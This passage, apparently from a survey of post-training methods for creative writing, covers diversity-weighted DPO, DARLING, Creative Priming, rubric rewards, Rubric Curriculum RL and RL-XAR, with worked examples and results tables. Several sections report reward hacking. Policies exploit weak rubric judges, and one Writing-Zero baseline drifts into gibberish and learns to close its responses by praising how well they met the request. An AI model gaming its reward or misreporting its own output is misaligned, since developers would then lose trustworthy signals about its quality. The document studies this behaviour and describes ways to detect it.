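Suppose that in 100 pairs of lighthouse stories, the preferred story ends with a delivery 80 times and a burning 20 times. In ordinary DPO, the deliveries start with four times as much total influence as the burnings. If each pair is instead weighted by its preferred story's deviation, and each delivery has a deviation of 0.2 and each burning 0.8, the two groups have equal influence, because 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8.

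The team trained on stories and votes from r/WritingPrompts, which LitBench also uses. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the new method made the stories 23% more diverse but lowered their quality score by 5%, and that human testers supported the findings. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The much smaller Llama model that the team trained also wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom.

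The weights need no new labels, because a program can calculate them from the stories. A developer can make the effect stronger or weaker by changing how steeply the weight rises with deviation, then running DPO again. But the method amplifies bad labels. An unusual story that won by a few lucky votes gets as much extra weight as one that readers loved. The weights also stay fixed during training, so they don't adjust if the policy starts to overuse an ending that was rare in the data.

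### Rewarding quality and variety together

In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on what the policy is writing now. DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a trained classifier to sort each group of G drafts into sets with much the same content. A draft's reward is then

quality × (G − size of its set) / (G − 1)

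Suppose six of eight drafts end with a delivery and have a quality score of 0.9. The other two have endings of their own and score 0.7 and 0.3:

| Draft | Quality | Size of its set | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six deliveries | 0.9 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Good unusual draft | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.38 |
| Poor unusual draft | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

Only the good unusual draft becomes more likely. If its ending later became common, its reward would fall. Because the developer multiplies the two scores rather than adding them, a worthless draft earns nothing for being different. Still, the poor unusual draft earns more than the six excellent ones, so the policy may give up a lot of quality for variety. Requiring a minimum quality for the bonus, as with similes, would guard against this.

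The measure of variety matters as much as the formula. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories from models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening. Standard measures based on wording or general meaning can miss this loss.

If a developer knows which kinds of story should appear, specifying the mix is more direct. Dierking and colleagues propose maximising the reward while keeping the share of each viewpoint close to a chosen target, with an LLM judge identifying the viewpoints. For fiction, the target might be 60% hopeful endings and 40% bleak ones. This controls endings precisely but does not encourage kinds of variety the developer hasn't thought of.

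### How Creative Priming works

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding creative responses is partly self-defeating, because training makes a successful response more likely to recur, and once it recurs it is no longer new. They therefore leave the model that writes the responses unchanged and train a separate priming model to write short pieces of advice called primers. Both models start as Qwen3-8B.

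For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The priming model writes eight primers.
2. The response model writes eight responses with each primer, making 64 in total.
3. Each primer earns a reward based mainly on its eight responses.
4. GRPO updates the priming model.

The reward multiplies several scores, so a primer has to do well on all of them. One combines the quality of the responses with their distance from what the response model writes without a primer. Two more measure how much the responses differ from one another and from the responses to other primers. An LLM judge also rates the primer itself. The priming model is a policy too and could start giving the same advice every time, so the last two scores reward primers that differ from others for the same prompt and from those for different prompts.

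One test prompt is to describe the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. Without a primer, the model describes an iridescent sky and floating platforms. With a primer to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era, it describes an obsidian tablet threaded with pulsing metal.

This example also shows that a primer can contain more than a general method. The primer suggests "a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light", and the response begins with a hand-carved tablet, so much of the idea came from the priming model.

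Albalak and colleagues compared the method with DARLING and diversified GRPO. Diversified GRPO, their reinforcement learning version of Chung and colleagues' approach, multiplies a draft's quality by its average distance from the rest of its group. They tested each method on 100 open-ended prompts, with 64 responses per prompt. All three trained methods in the table also had a reward for differing from the original model. The last column shows the number of distinct responses left after removing any that were too poor or too close to what the original model writes.

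| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct responses | Distinct, good and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Untrained model writing primers | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative Priming produced 39% more responses of the desired kind than DARLING and three times as many as diversified GRPO. It had an advantage in training because it scored 64 responses per prompt, while the other two scored eight. Increasing diversified GRPO to 64 didn't help, and its quality fell to 69.1. DARLING wasn't tested with 64, although it trained for five times as many passes through the data.

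The trained priming model also worked with models that were not used in its training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct responses rose from 2.8 to 28.5 and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. A developer can therefore add variety to a model whose weights are unavailable, but must generate a primer for every response.

The results don't fully support the claim that a model must learn the creative process separately. The models trained directly with diversified GRPO and DARLING also wrote much better primers than the untrained model, so they had apparently learned something general about producing ideas. Only some of the test prompts ask for fiction, such as a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, while another asks for a four-character password. An LLM judged the quality of the responses.

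The main attraction for developers is that they can read the primers. If the stories are varied but too often depend on an impossible object, a developer can check the primers for advice to use one and penalise that advice. The response model's prose style changes less than with the other two methods. This is useful if readers already like the style, but a primer can't teach the model to write better than it already can.

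### Starting from a more varied model

Preference training does little to increase the likelihood of stories that the reference model almost never writes, so another approach is to make the model's writing more varied beforehand. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues the pretraining of a base model on creative writing before reinforcement learning. The model loses the ability to follow instructions, which the method restores by adding the difference between the weights of the instruction-tuned and base models, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1.

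*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) builds training examples by switching between a base model and its instruction-tuned version within a single response. The base model supplies many of the words at points where the next word is most uncertain. Special markers enclose its contributions, and the fine-tuned model learns to insert the markers itself when a passage could use more freedom. People rated its stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B, though, the stories' automatic relevance rating fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

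Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied if the training examples are varied enough. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains on several deliberately different responses to each prompt and adds random noise to part of the model's input, so that different noise leads to different stories. On Reddit story prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's diversity score from 30.2 to 41.4 and its LLM-judged quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised quality to 43.7 but barely changed diversity.

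### Whether variety matters to someone who reads one story

A person who asks for a lighthouse story usually reads only one, so they can't see that the model would have written nearly the same story for everyone else. If readers prefer stories about deliveries, it might seem best to give each of them one. This is a reasonable objection to increasing variety, particularly through methods that lower quality. Diversified GRPO's drop in quality from 90.5 to 77.3 affects every reader, including those who never ask for a second story.

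But when two kinds of story are almost equally good, a reader gains very little from the loss of variety. In the example with two endings, stories from the policy that writes 98% deliveries would beat stories from one that writes half of each in only about 52% of comparisons. And anyone who asks for ten drafts has little to choose from, because almost all of them have the same ending.

The narrowing may also affect single stories. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared the OLMo models' continuations of *New Yorker* stories with the original writers' own text. The writers stay on one subject in some passages and change it abruptly in others. In the fully trained model's continuations, the shifts from one sentence to the next varied 22% less in size. An automatic classifier found conflict in about 20% of the writers' sentences and 7.5% of the model's, while emotionally neutral sentences made up 29%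 of the writers' text and 45% of the model's. The base model had conflict in 47% of its sentences, so some reduction was reasonable, but training reduced it too far.

The trained model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one from the internet. A novelist who asks for help with one chapter would notice this even if no one else used the model. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they found the continuations flat, so any link between these measurements and readers' enjoyment is still a guess.

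A developer can test how much variety matters for a product by giving one group of readers a single story each and another group ten each, all from the same model. If the second group's ratings fall from story to story, even when the stories appear in random order, the readers are probably tiring of the repetition.

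## Rubric Curriculum RL and rewards from comparing stories

Several of the methods so far depend on comparing two stories. RLHF trains a reward model on these comparisons, and DPO trains the policy on them directly. A developer can also use a pairwise reward, where a judge compares the policy's newest drafts with one another during reinforcement learning and the winners receive the reward.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines a pairwise reward with a rubric that grows during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, so training needs no human labels or stronger model. The method builds on two earlier ideas, scoring responses against a checklist and comparing drafts within a group.

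### A checklist for each prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) trained models on about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. A language model, guided by a reference answer, wrote the criteria and labelled each essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During GRPO training, an LLM judge used the rubric to score 16 responses to each question.

The team tried two ways of producing the score. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Suppose the rubric for the lighthouse story has one of each:

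- The letter changes what the keeper does (essential).
- The keeper has a believable reason for acting (important).
- The sea matters to the plot (optional).
- The ending isn't sentimental (pitfall).

A story that fails only on the ending earns 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights.

The implicit version worked best. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, training with it led to scores up to 31% higher than training with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what mattered in each case.

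Stories have no reference answers to base a rubric on. In a smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the HealthBench score was 23.9% without a rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers, and 35.9% with rubrics it wrote after seeing them. The 32.0% result is the most relevant to fiction, which they didn't test.

Some of the same researchers later found that policies exploit these rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three stronger judges to recheck the criteria that the training judge credited a policy with newly satisfying. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. The weak judge often accepted responses that met only part of a criterion. A stronger training judge made far fewer mistakes, but the rubric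 itself then became the problem. Judges using it preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points but became less accurate, concise and relevant.

### Comparing drafts in Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise reward for writing. Its trained reward model takes two responses, generates criteria for that pair, critiques both and scores each from 0 to 10. The reward depends only on which response scores higher.

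For each prompt, the policy writes a group of drafts, and the algorithm picks one at random as the opponent for the others. Drafts that beat the opponent get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. Because the opponent comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves. An unusually good or bad opponent would give nearly all the other drafts the same result, so the method discards a group of 16 if 13 or more of the results agree.

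Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way and compared it with a copy trained using GRPO and an ordinary reward model. On their own test set, the pairwise version scored 3.84 and the other model 2.83, up from 1.23 before training. These scores came from a separate reward model and closely tracked human judgments. On WritingBench, the pairwise version scored lower, 8.29 against 8.87, but the team considers the higher score inflated because the other model had begun to write gibberish. That model had also learned to end its responses by explaining how well they met the request. The pairwise version's explanations were 86% shorter.

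The pairwise judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model, agreeing with the labels on 57.5% of creative writing pairs compared with 64.7%. Raychev and colleagues' online DPO experiments also showed that the most accurate judge isn't always the best one to train with. A possible reason here is that the ordinary reward model's mistakes were easier for the policy to exploit. But the experiment changed several things at once, since the pairwise judge also reasoned before deciding and the policy used a different update rule.

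The human evidence is weak. For this test, the team trained a stronger model in both ways. People rated the pairwise version better on 28 of 166 prompts, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. The difference between 28 and 18 could be due to chance.

### Why a model might be able to teach itself

Writing-Zero trained its judge on human preferences and on critiques written by a stronger model. Motwani and colleagues use neither and rely on the generation-verification gap, the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had already defined such a gap for models that train on their own judgments.

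Motwani and colleagues define G as the average quality of one story from a model, and V as the average quality of the story the model picks from N of its own. The model has a gap if V − G is positive for some N. To test for this, they had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each compare every pair among N of its own stories and keep the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. The chosen stories won more than half the time even at N = 2, and they won more often as N increased. The gap was larger for the 8B model.

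For N = 2, the gap is the product of two factors:

gap = average difference in quality between two drafts × the judge's advantage over chance

The second factor gives more weight to pairs that differ more. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, every pair of drafts differs by 0.2, and the model picks the better draft 60% of the time. The gap is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.02, so letting the model choose raises average quality by 0.02 over choosing at random.

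Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training step improves the policy whenever this gap is positive. The formula also shows three ways self-training can fail. The drafts may become too similar, which takes the first factor to zero. The judge may be unable to rank them, which takes the second factor to zero. Or the policy may learn a fault that the judge scores highly, which makes the second factor negative, so training makes the stories worse.

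On some tasks, models are no better at verifying outputs than at generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap on a test of factual questions, and another that found cases where models were better at generating.

### How the rubric grows

For each prompt, Rubric Curriculum RL works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight stories.
2. The frozen judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time and picks a winner.
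3. Each story's reward on a criterion is its win rate, the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. A weighted average of the win rates becomes the reward for GRPO, in the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The full rubric has 13 criteria, but training starts with only one, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps, the method adds a criterion and gives it half the total weight. The earlier criteria share the other half equally.

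| Training steps | Newest criterion | Its weight | Weight of each earlier criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Following the prompt | 100% | – |
| 100–199 | Plot | 50% | 50% |
| 200–299 | Characters | 50% | 25% |
| 500–599 | Emotional resonance | 50% | 10% |
| 1,200–1,299 | Originality | 50% | 4.2% |

The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained each model on a single criterion. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell, so the curriculum moves on at about that point. OpenAI saw the same kind of overoptimisation with its summaries.

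Judging the criteria separately gives the policy more information about each one. If a judge gives one overall verdict on 13 equally weighted criteria, a story with better dialogue may still lose because of its plot. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, for two closely matched stories, an overall verdict carries about 1/169 (1/13²) as much statistical information about dialogue as a verdict on dialogue alone. Separate verdicts take 13 comparisons instead of one, so the gain per comparison is about thirteenfold.

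### Four stories and a cycle

Suppose the policy writes four lighthouse stories, and an LLM judge scores A, B and C at 8 out of 10 and D at 7. The average is 7.75, so A, B and C each have an advantage of +0.25 and D has −0.75. Training discourages D but treats the other three as equally good.

Comparing the stories in pairs may separate them. If the judge consistently ranks them A, B, C, D, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. But the judge's choices can also be inconsistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D, then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3.

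| Story | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from a consistent ranking | Advantage from the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| B | 8 | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| C | 8 | +0.25 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| D | 7 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With the cycle, the comparisons add no information beyond the scores. The top three stories tie again, and training pushes D down three times as hard as it pushes each of the others up.

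Adding another criterion can break the tie. If the next criterion is plot, the judge might rank the stories B, A, C, D. With the two criteria weighted equally, the rewards are 0.67 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.50 for C and 0 for D. B now has the largest advantage, +0.33, and C has an advantage of zero.

If two stories are equally good, the judge still has to choose one, so the policy learns from an essentially random choice. Tied scores would have left the policy unchanged. Over many groups these random rewards should largely cancel out, but they make training noisier.

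Win rates always average one half within a group, so the policy can't raise its average reward by exploiting a generous judge. It can still learn a trick that the judge overrates, such as a gimmicky twist. The twist stops raising a draft's win rate only when every draft in the group has one, and by then the policy has already learned to use it.

Because the average reward is constant, the developer also can't follow progress by watching it. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with rewards from tournaments between drafts, and relied on separate tests instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check for rubric scores that a developer could adapt. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and a growing difference between their scores is a warning of reward hacking.

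### What happened to Qwen3-4B

Motwani and colleagues used Rubric Curriculum RL to train Qwen3-4B on 200 story prompts for 1,300 steps. For comparison, they trained another copy with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using absolute scores and a fixed rubric. The second copy's reward rose almost to its maximum, but its win rate against the original model on FictionBench, which compares stories in pairs, did not improve consistently during training. Over five runs, that win rate levelled off between about 55% and 65%, while Rubric Curriculum RL reached about 75%.

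| Measure | Original model | Fixed rubric | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, win rate against the original | – | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing V3, win rate judged by GPT-5.2 | – | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing V3, win rate judged by Claude 4.5 Opus | – | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing V3, rubric score from GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Creative Writing V3, rubric score from Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
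| Repetition of phrases (lower is better) | 11.5 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Entropy compared with the start of training | – | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Claude preferred the new stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average score than the original model's stories. A policy trained to win comparisons may have an advantage on tests that use them, so the improvement depends partly on how it is measured. DeepSeek V3.2, the third judge, favoured the new method on both measures.

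Three professional annotators with creative writing experience also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the original Qwen3-4B and one from the trained model, and they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Its win rate was lowest for coherence, at 61.5%. Any two annotators agreed on the better story in 77% to 85% of cases, far more often than the students in the story-pair study. There was no sign that they simply preferred longer stories.

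This is among the stronger human evidence for any method so far, but the annotators didn't read stories from the fixed-rubric model. The evidence that the new method beats a fixed rubric therefore comes only from automatic judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories to the fixed-rubric model's 71.4% of the time.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's choice of each token is. A ratio of 0.93 means the policy kept nearly all of its initial unpredictability, while the fixed-rubric policy lost about a quarter. Keeping it helps training because the judge can only choose between the drafts in a group if they differ. The ratio doesn't show that the plots or endings stayed as varied as the wording.

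The method also helped Qwen3-4B compete with larger models, raising its stories' win rate against Qwen3-14B's from 1.8% to 27.9%. Larger models benefited more. The trained version's win rate over the original was 54.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Each model judged its own work, so the largest was a better judge as well as a better writer. All of these models are small by current standards, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

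### Comparisons or curriculum

The method changes two things at once, so Motwani and colleagues also tested each without the other:

| Reward | Rubric | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing V3 Elo (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | Fixed | 57.5% | 1210 |
| Comparisons | Fixed | 69.6% | 1195 |
| Absolute scores | Growing | 55.7% | 1357 |
| Comparisons | Growing | 73.9% | 1577 |

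On FictionBench, rewards from comparing stories added 12 points with the fixed rubric, and the curriculum added only 4 more. With absolute scores, the curriculum didn't help. Each FictionBench test uses just 40 pairs of stories, and GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times. Chance in the choice of stories could easily move a result by 7 points, so the curriculum's extra 4 may be due to chance.

The Elo ratings suggest nearly the opposite. In those ratings, comparing stories made no difference with a fixed rubric, the curriculum helped by itself, and using both worked much better than using either alone. It is hard to say which test to believe. The curriculum does seem to help the policy stay varied, because without it the entropy ratio fell to 0.83 within 300 steps.

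The order of the criteria matters less than one might expect. Motwani and colleagues arranged them like a writing course, from following the prompt to originality. Three random orders did as well or better, with FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Giving all the active criteria equal weight instead of favouring the newest one gave 72.1%, so the extra weight may not matter much either.

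Randomly leaving out criteria from a fixed rubric, while still using absolute scores, raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%. This is a simple alternative if most of the benefit comes from changing the target. Adding a KL penalty to the full method cut its win rate to 50.5%, which eliminated the improvement.

Another experiment with Qwen3-4B gives more support to changing the reward than to comparisons. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reviews the policy's responses every five steps and can revise the criteria, the scoring method or the way the scores are combined. The table shows results on WritingBench and the share of responses with known signs of reward hacking:

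| Training reward | WritingBench | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| Comparisons, with criteria adapted to each pair | 56.4 | 10.1% |
| *EvoRS* | 57.0 | 6.5% |

Comparing stories led to less reward hacking than a fixed rubric but no better writing. Using the final version of the evolving reward from the start of training gave a score of only 56.3, so changing the reward during training seems to matter, as does its final form. All the differences in writing quality are small, though.

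### When the criteria are easier to check

Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment on HealthBench, with 13 general criteria for health advice and a new one every 50 steps. The table shows the improvements over the original Qwen3-4B. The second column covers the part of the benchmark whose criteria several doctors confirmed.

| Method | Full HealthBench | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
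| Rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Curriculum, comparisons | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Here the curriculum provided most of the gain and comparisons added little, the reverse of the FictionBench result. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer. But "Does the story have a clear plot?" has no obvious pass mark, so comparing the story with another one helps.

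This explanation is sensible and gives a developer a way to save computing. An absolute check is enough for criteria that a judge can apply reliably to one story, such as whether the keeper opens the letter, so the developer needs to compare stories only on the other criteria.

Research reports fall between the two. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write them. After one pass through the data, rewarding win rates gave a score of 46.3, compared with 42.8 for the best method using absolute scores. After two passes, the scores were nearly equal, at 50.6 and 50.7. Comparisons helped the model learn faster here but did not clearly raise its final score.

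### The cost of comparing everything

Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria active the judge has to make 364 decisions for each prompt. Sixteen stories would need 1,560. The number of decisions grows roughly with the square of the number of stories, whereas scoring each story separately takes only eight or sixteen decisions per criterion. Motwani and colleagues found the compute manageable for Qwen3-4B, which took one to three days to train on stories of up to about 1,000 tokens. With longer stories, each decision would also take more compute.

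A tournament needs fewer comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' simplest version, drafts meet in pairs, winners advance, and each win earns a point. Eight drafts need seven matches, so three tournaments with new random pairings take 21, against 28 for every pair. Using three tournaments scored 52.3 after one pass through the data, better than comparing every pair. But one tournament scored 42.4 and four scored 46.3, so it isn't clear that three is a good number in general. Writing-Zero uses a single random opponent, which takes even fewer comparisons (15 for 16 drafts), but each draft's reward depends on one result.

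### What the developer can control

As with other rubrics, a developer can change the reward by editing a criterion. The emotional resonance criterion already specifies that feelings shouldn't be "forced or sentimental". It has half of the total weight for 100 steps, then drops to 8.3% and ends at 4.2%. A developer who cares a lot about avoiding sentimentality could add a separate criterion for it or keep the weight of the emotional resonance criterion higher.

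*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single preference between two responses doesn't reveal which criteria each one met. Comparing stories on one criterion at a time recovers part of this information, because the developer can see from the win rates that a story won on dialogue and lost on plot. The win rates still show only that the dialogue was better than the other drafts', not whether it was good.

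For the same reason, comparisons work poorly for limits and targets. If the limit is 500 words and every draft exceeds it, one of them still wins. If the criterion is "uses fewer similes", the draft with the fewest always wins, so the policy may learn to use none. It would be better to check the word limit with a program and change the simile criterion to "uses similes sparingly and only where they help", though the new wording leaves more to the judge.

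The judge's own preferences are harder to change because it is a frozen copy of the original model. If that model favors sentimental endings, the judge may reward them even when the criterion discourages them. Before training, a developer can test for this bias with pairs of endings that differ only in sentimentality. The judge also stays the same while the policy improves, so it may eventually be unable to distinguish between the policy's better drafts.

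Someone also has to write the rubric, unless the developer learns the criteria from human writing. A fault that none of the 13 criteria covers doesn't lower a story's score, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that a policy can get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover while doing better on the rubric. A few readers who judge the stories without seeing the criteria can reveal such a decline.

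## RL-XAR and rewards learned from expert writing

A developer can learn a rubric from good human writing instead of writing one by hand. RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics) searches for criteria on which experts outscore a language model. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta developed the method after finding that LLM judges usually preferred machine-written text to expert writing, and described it in *Aligning Autoresearch* on October 30, 2026.

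### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Li and colleagues took well-written computer science papers, removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both the writers and the judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge.

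Using a rubric made this worse. GPT-5.6 wrote a general prompt for generating rubrics, and a model used it to turn each paper into a list of criteria for its missing section. The machine-written section scored higher than the expert's on these criteria every time.

LLM judges also disagree with experts about literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared reviews on topics they knew. AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human-written reviews. With an LLM as the judge, the human reviews had an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's had 2,490. Two LLM judges agreed with each other on overall quality about 75% of the time, but one of them agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. A developer therefore can't validate one LLM judge just by comparing its ratings with another's.

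There is similar evidence for fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 qualities, while an LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories. Neither the people nor the judge was told who wrote each story.

It isn't clear why this happens. One theory is that training makes models prefer predictable prose like their own, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found almost no such effect in two families of small models. Training did make them favour longer stories, and it left them without a consistent standard for "more creative". Judges can also mistake literary-sounding words for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, got high ratings from OpenAI's models for phrases such as "eschaton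 pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

### How training reinforces the fault

Suppose a novelist has established that the lighthouse keeper has debts, a brother, a broken lamp, a storm on the way and a letter that isn't his. A rubric generated from the story so far gives a point for each of these that the next passage mentions. The policy writes four continuations:

| Draft | Things mentioned | Advantage |
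|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.5 |

GRPO raises the probability of the draft that crams in everything and lowers the probability of the most selective one. The novelist's own next passage, which stays with the letter, would score 1, lower than any of the drafts.

The judge undervalues experts and also misranks a model's own drafts. The first error need not imply the second, but this judge favours coverage in both comparisons. Li and colleagues saw this in the research papers, where the ordinary rubrics listed claims, methods and results that a section should contain. The models scored well by writing a condensed version of the whole paper, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

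### Learning the rubric

RL-XAR changes the prompt that generates the rubrics, which Li and colleagues call the meta-prompt. It works as follows:

1. Take a passage by an expert and have a model write its own version from the same context.
2. Use the meta-prompt to generate a rubric from the context, with four to six weighted criteria. The model that writes the rubric sees neither version.
3. Have a judge score both versions from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The gap is the expert's weighted average minus the model's, after a penalty for missing the target length.
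4. Show another model, the optimiser, the meta-prompt, the scores and the judge's reasons, starting with the examples where the expert did worst. The optimiser rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap.

After several rewrites, the developer keeps the best meta-prompt and trains the policy with GRPO, using the new rubrics as the reward. The developer then repeats the process on the trained policy's writing until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

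The optimiser is instructed to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It has no access to the passages themselves, and it must keep its guidance under about 1,600 words, so it can't add a new rule for every failure.

In the first trial, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections, generated the rubrics and judged the results, while Kimi K2.6 was the optimiser. They worked on 32 sections from eight papers, and Li and colleagues checked each meta-prompt on 20 sections from five other papers. On those, the average gap went from −4.2 to +2.76 at the fifth of seven iterations. The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. (Those final scores differ by 2.3, so they probably come from a different iteration.)

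The test covered only five papers, and +2.76 is the best of seven results, so it is probably a little too high. The change of sign looks more reliable, since the gap was between +1.65 and +2.15 when three other judges applied the same rubrics.

### What the learned rubrics reward

The optimised meta-prompt gives the most weight, 35% to 40%, to whether a section stays within its scope. Choosing the right material gets 25% to 30%, and concision and precision make up the rest. The prompt tells the rubric writer that "Omission Is a Virtue" and that a passage with accurate but misplaced detail should score below a plainer one that stays within its scope.

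This corrects the earlier fault, but some of the rules are crude. For example, one rule penalizes abstracts for reporting exact results, even though readers of medical research expect them, so a policy trained on it could learn to be vague.

A more basic worry is that the optimiser may find criteria that separate human writing from machine writing instead of good writing from bad. *StoryAlign* had this problem when it paired human stories with machine-written ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) shows how easily such pairs can mislead. It tested whether Pangram, an AI-text detector, could predict 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Pangram was right 65% of the time, better than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, but nearly all its success came from pairs of one human and one machine-written text. It did little better than guessing on the others.

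Li and colleagues have some evidence that their rubrics do more than detect human writing. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points, middling ones by 0.95 and weak ones by 0.37. All three groups were human-written, so a rubric that merely detected human writing should have favoured them about equally. However, Muse Spark rated the papers' quality, so the result shows only that the rubrics agree with another model's ratings.

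Chakrabarty and colleagues' own reward model avoids much of the problem by learning from edits. Professional writers revised 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, and each revision became the preferred version in a pair. Both versions have much the same content, so most of the differences are changes the writer thought worth making. The best reward model agreed with 74% of the quality judgments. It also reached 67% on pairs in which people had written both texts, so it had learned more than how to detect machine-written text. However, someone has to pay for the edits, whereas RL-XAR uses writing that already exists.

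### Training Qwen3.5-27B

Li and colleagues used RL-XAR to train Qwen3.5-27B on three tasks. The first was the missing-section task, which used 561 papers. In the second, the model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel, ending in the middle of a scene, and wrote the next 300 or so. In the third, it wrote a section of a Wikipedia article from the article's title and the section's heading. A larger Qwen model judged the drafts during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final results on a scale where the human original scores 10.

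| Task | Before | After RL-XAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The story result is striking for a model of this size, but the final judge used the same learned rubrics that provided the reward in training. The other companies' models had never trained on those rubrics, so their lower scores don't show that they write worse stories.

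The research papers allow a fairer comparison, because Li and colleagues learned three sets of rubrics and trained on only the first two. The overall score for papers is a model's lowest score on any of the three:
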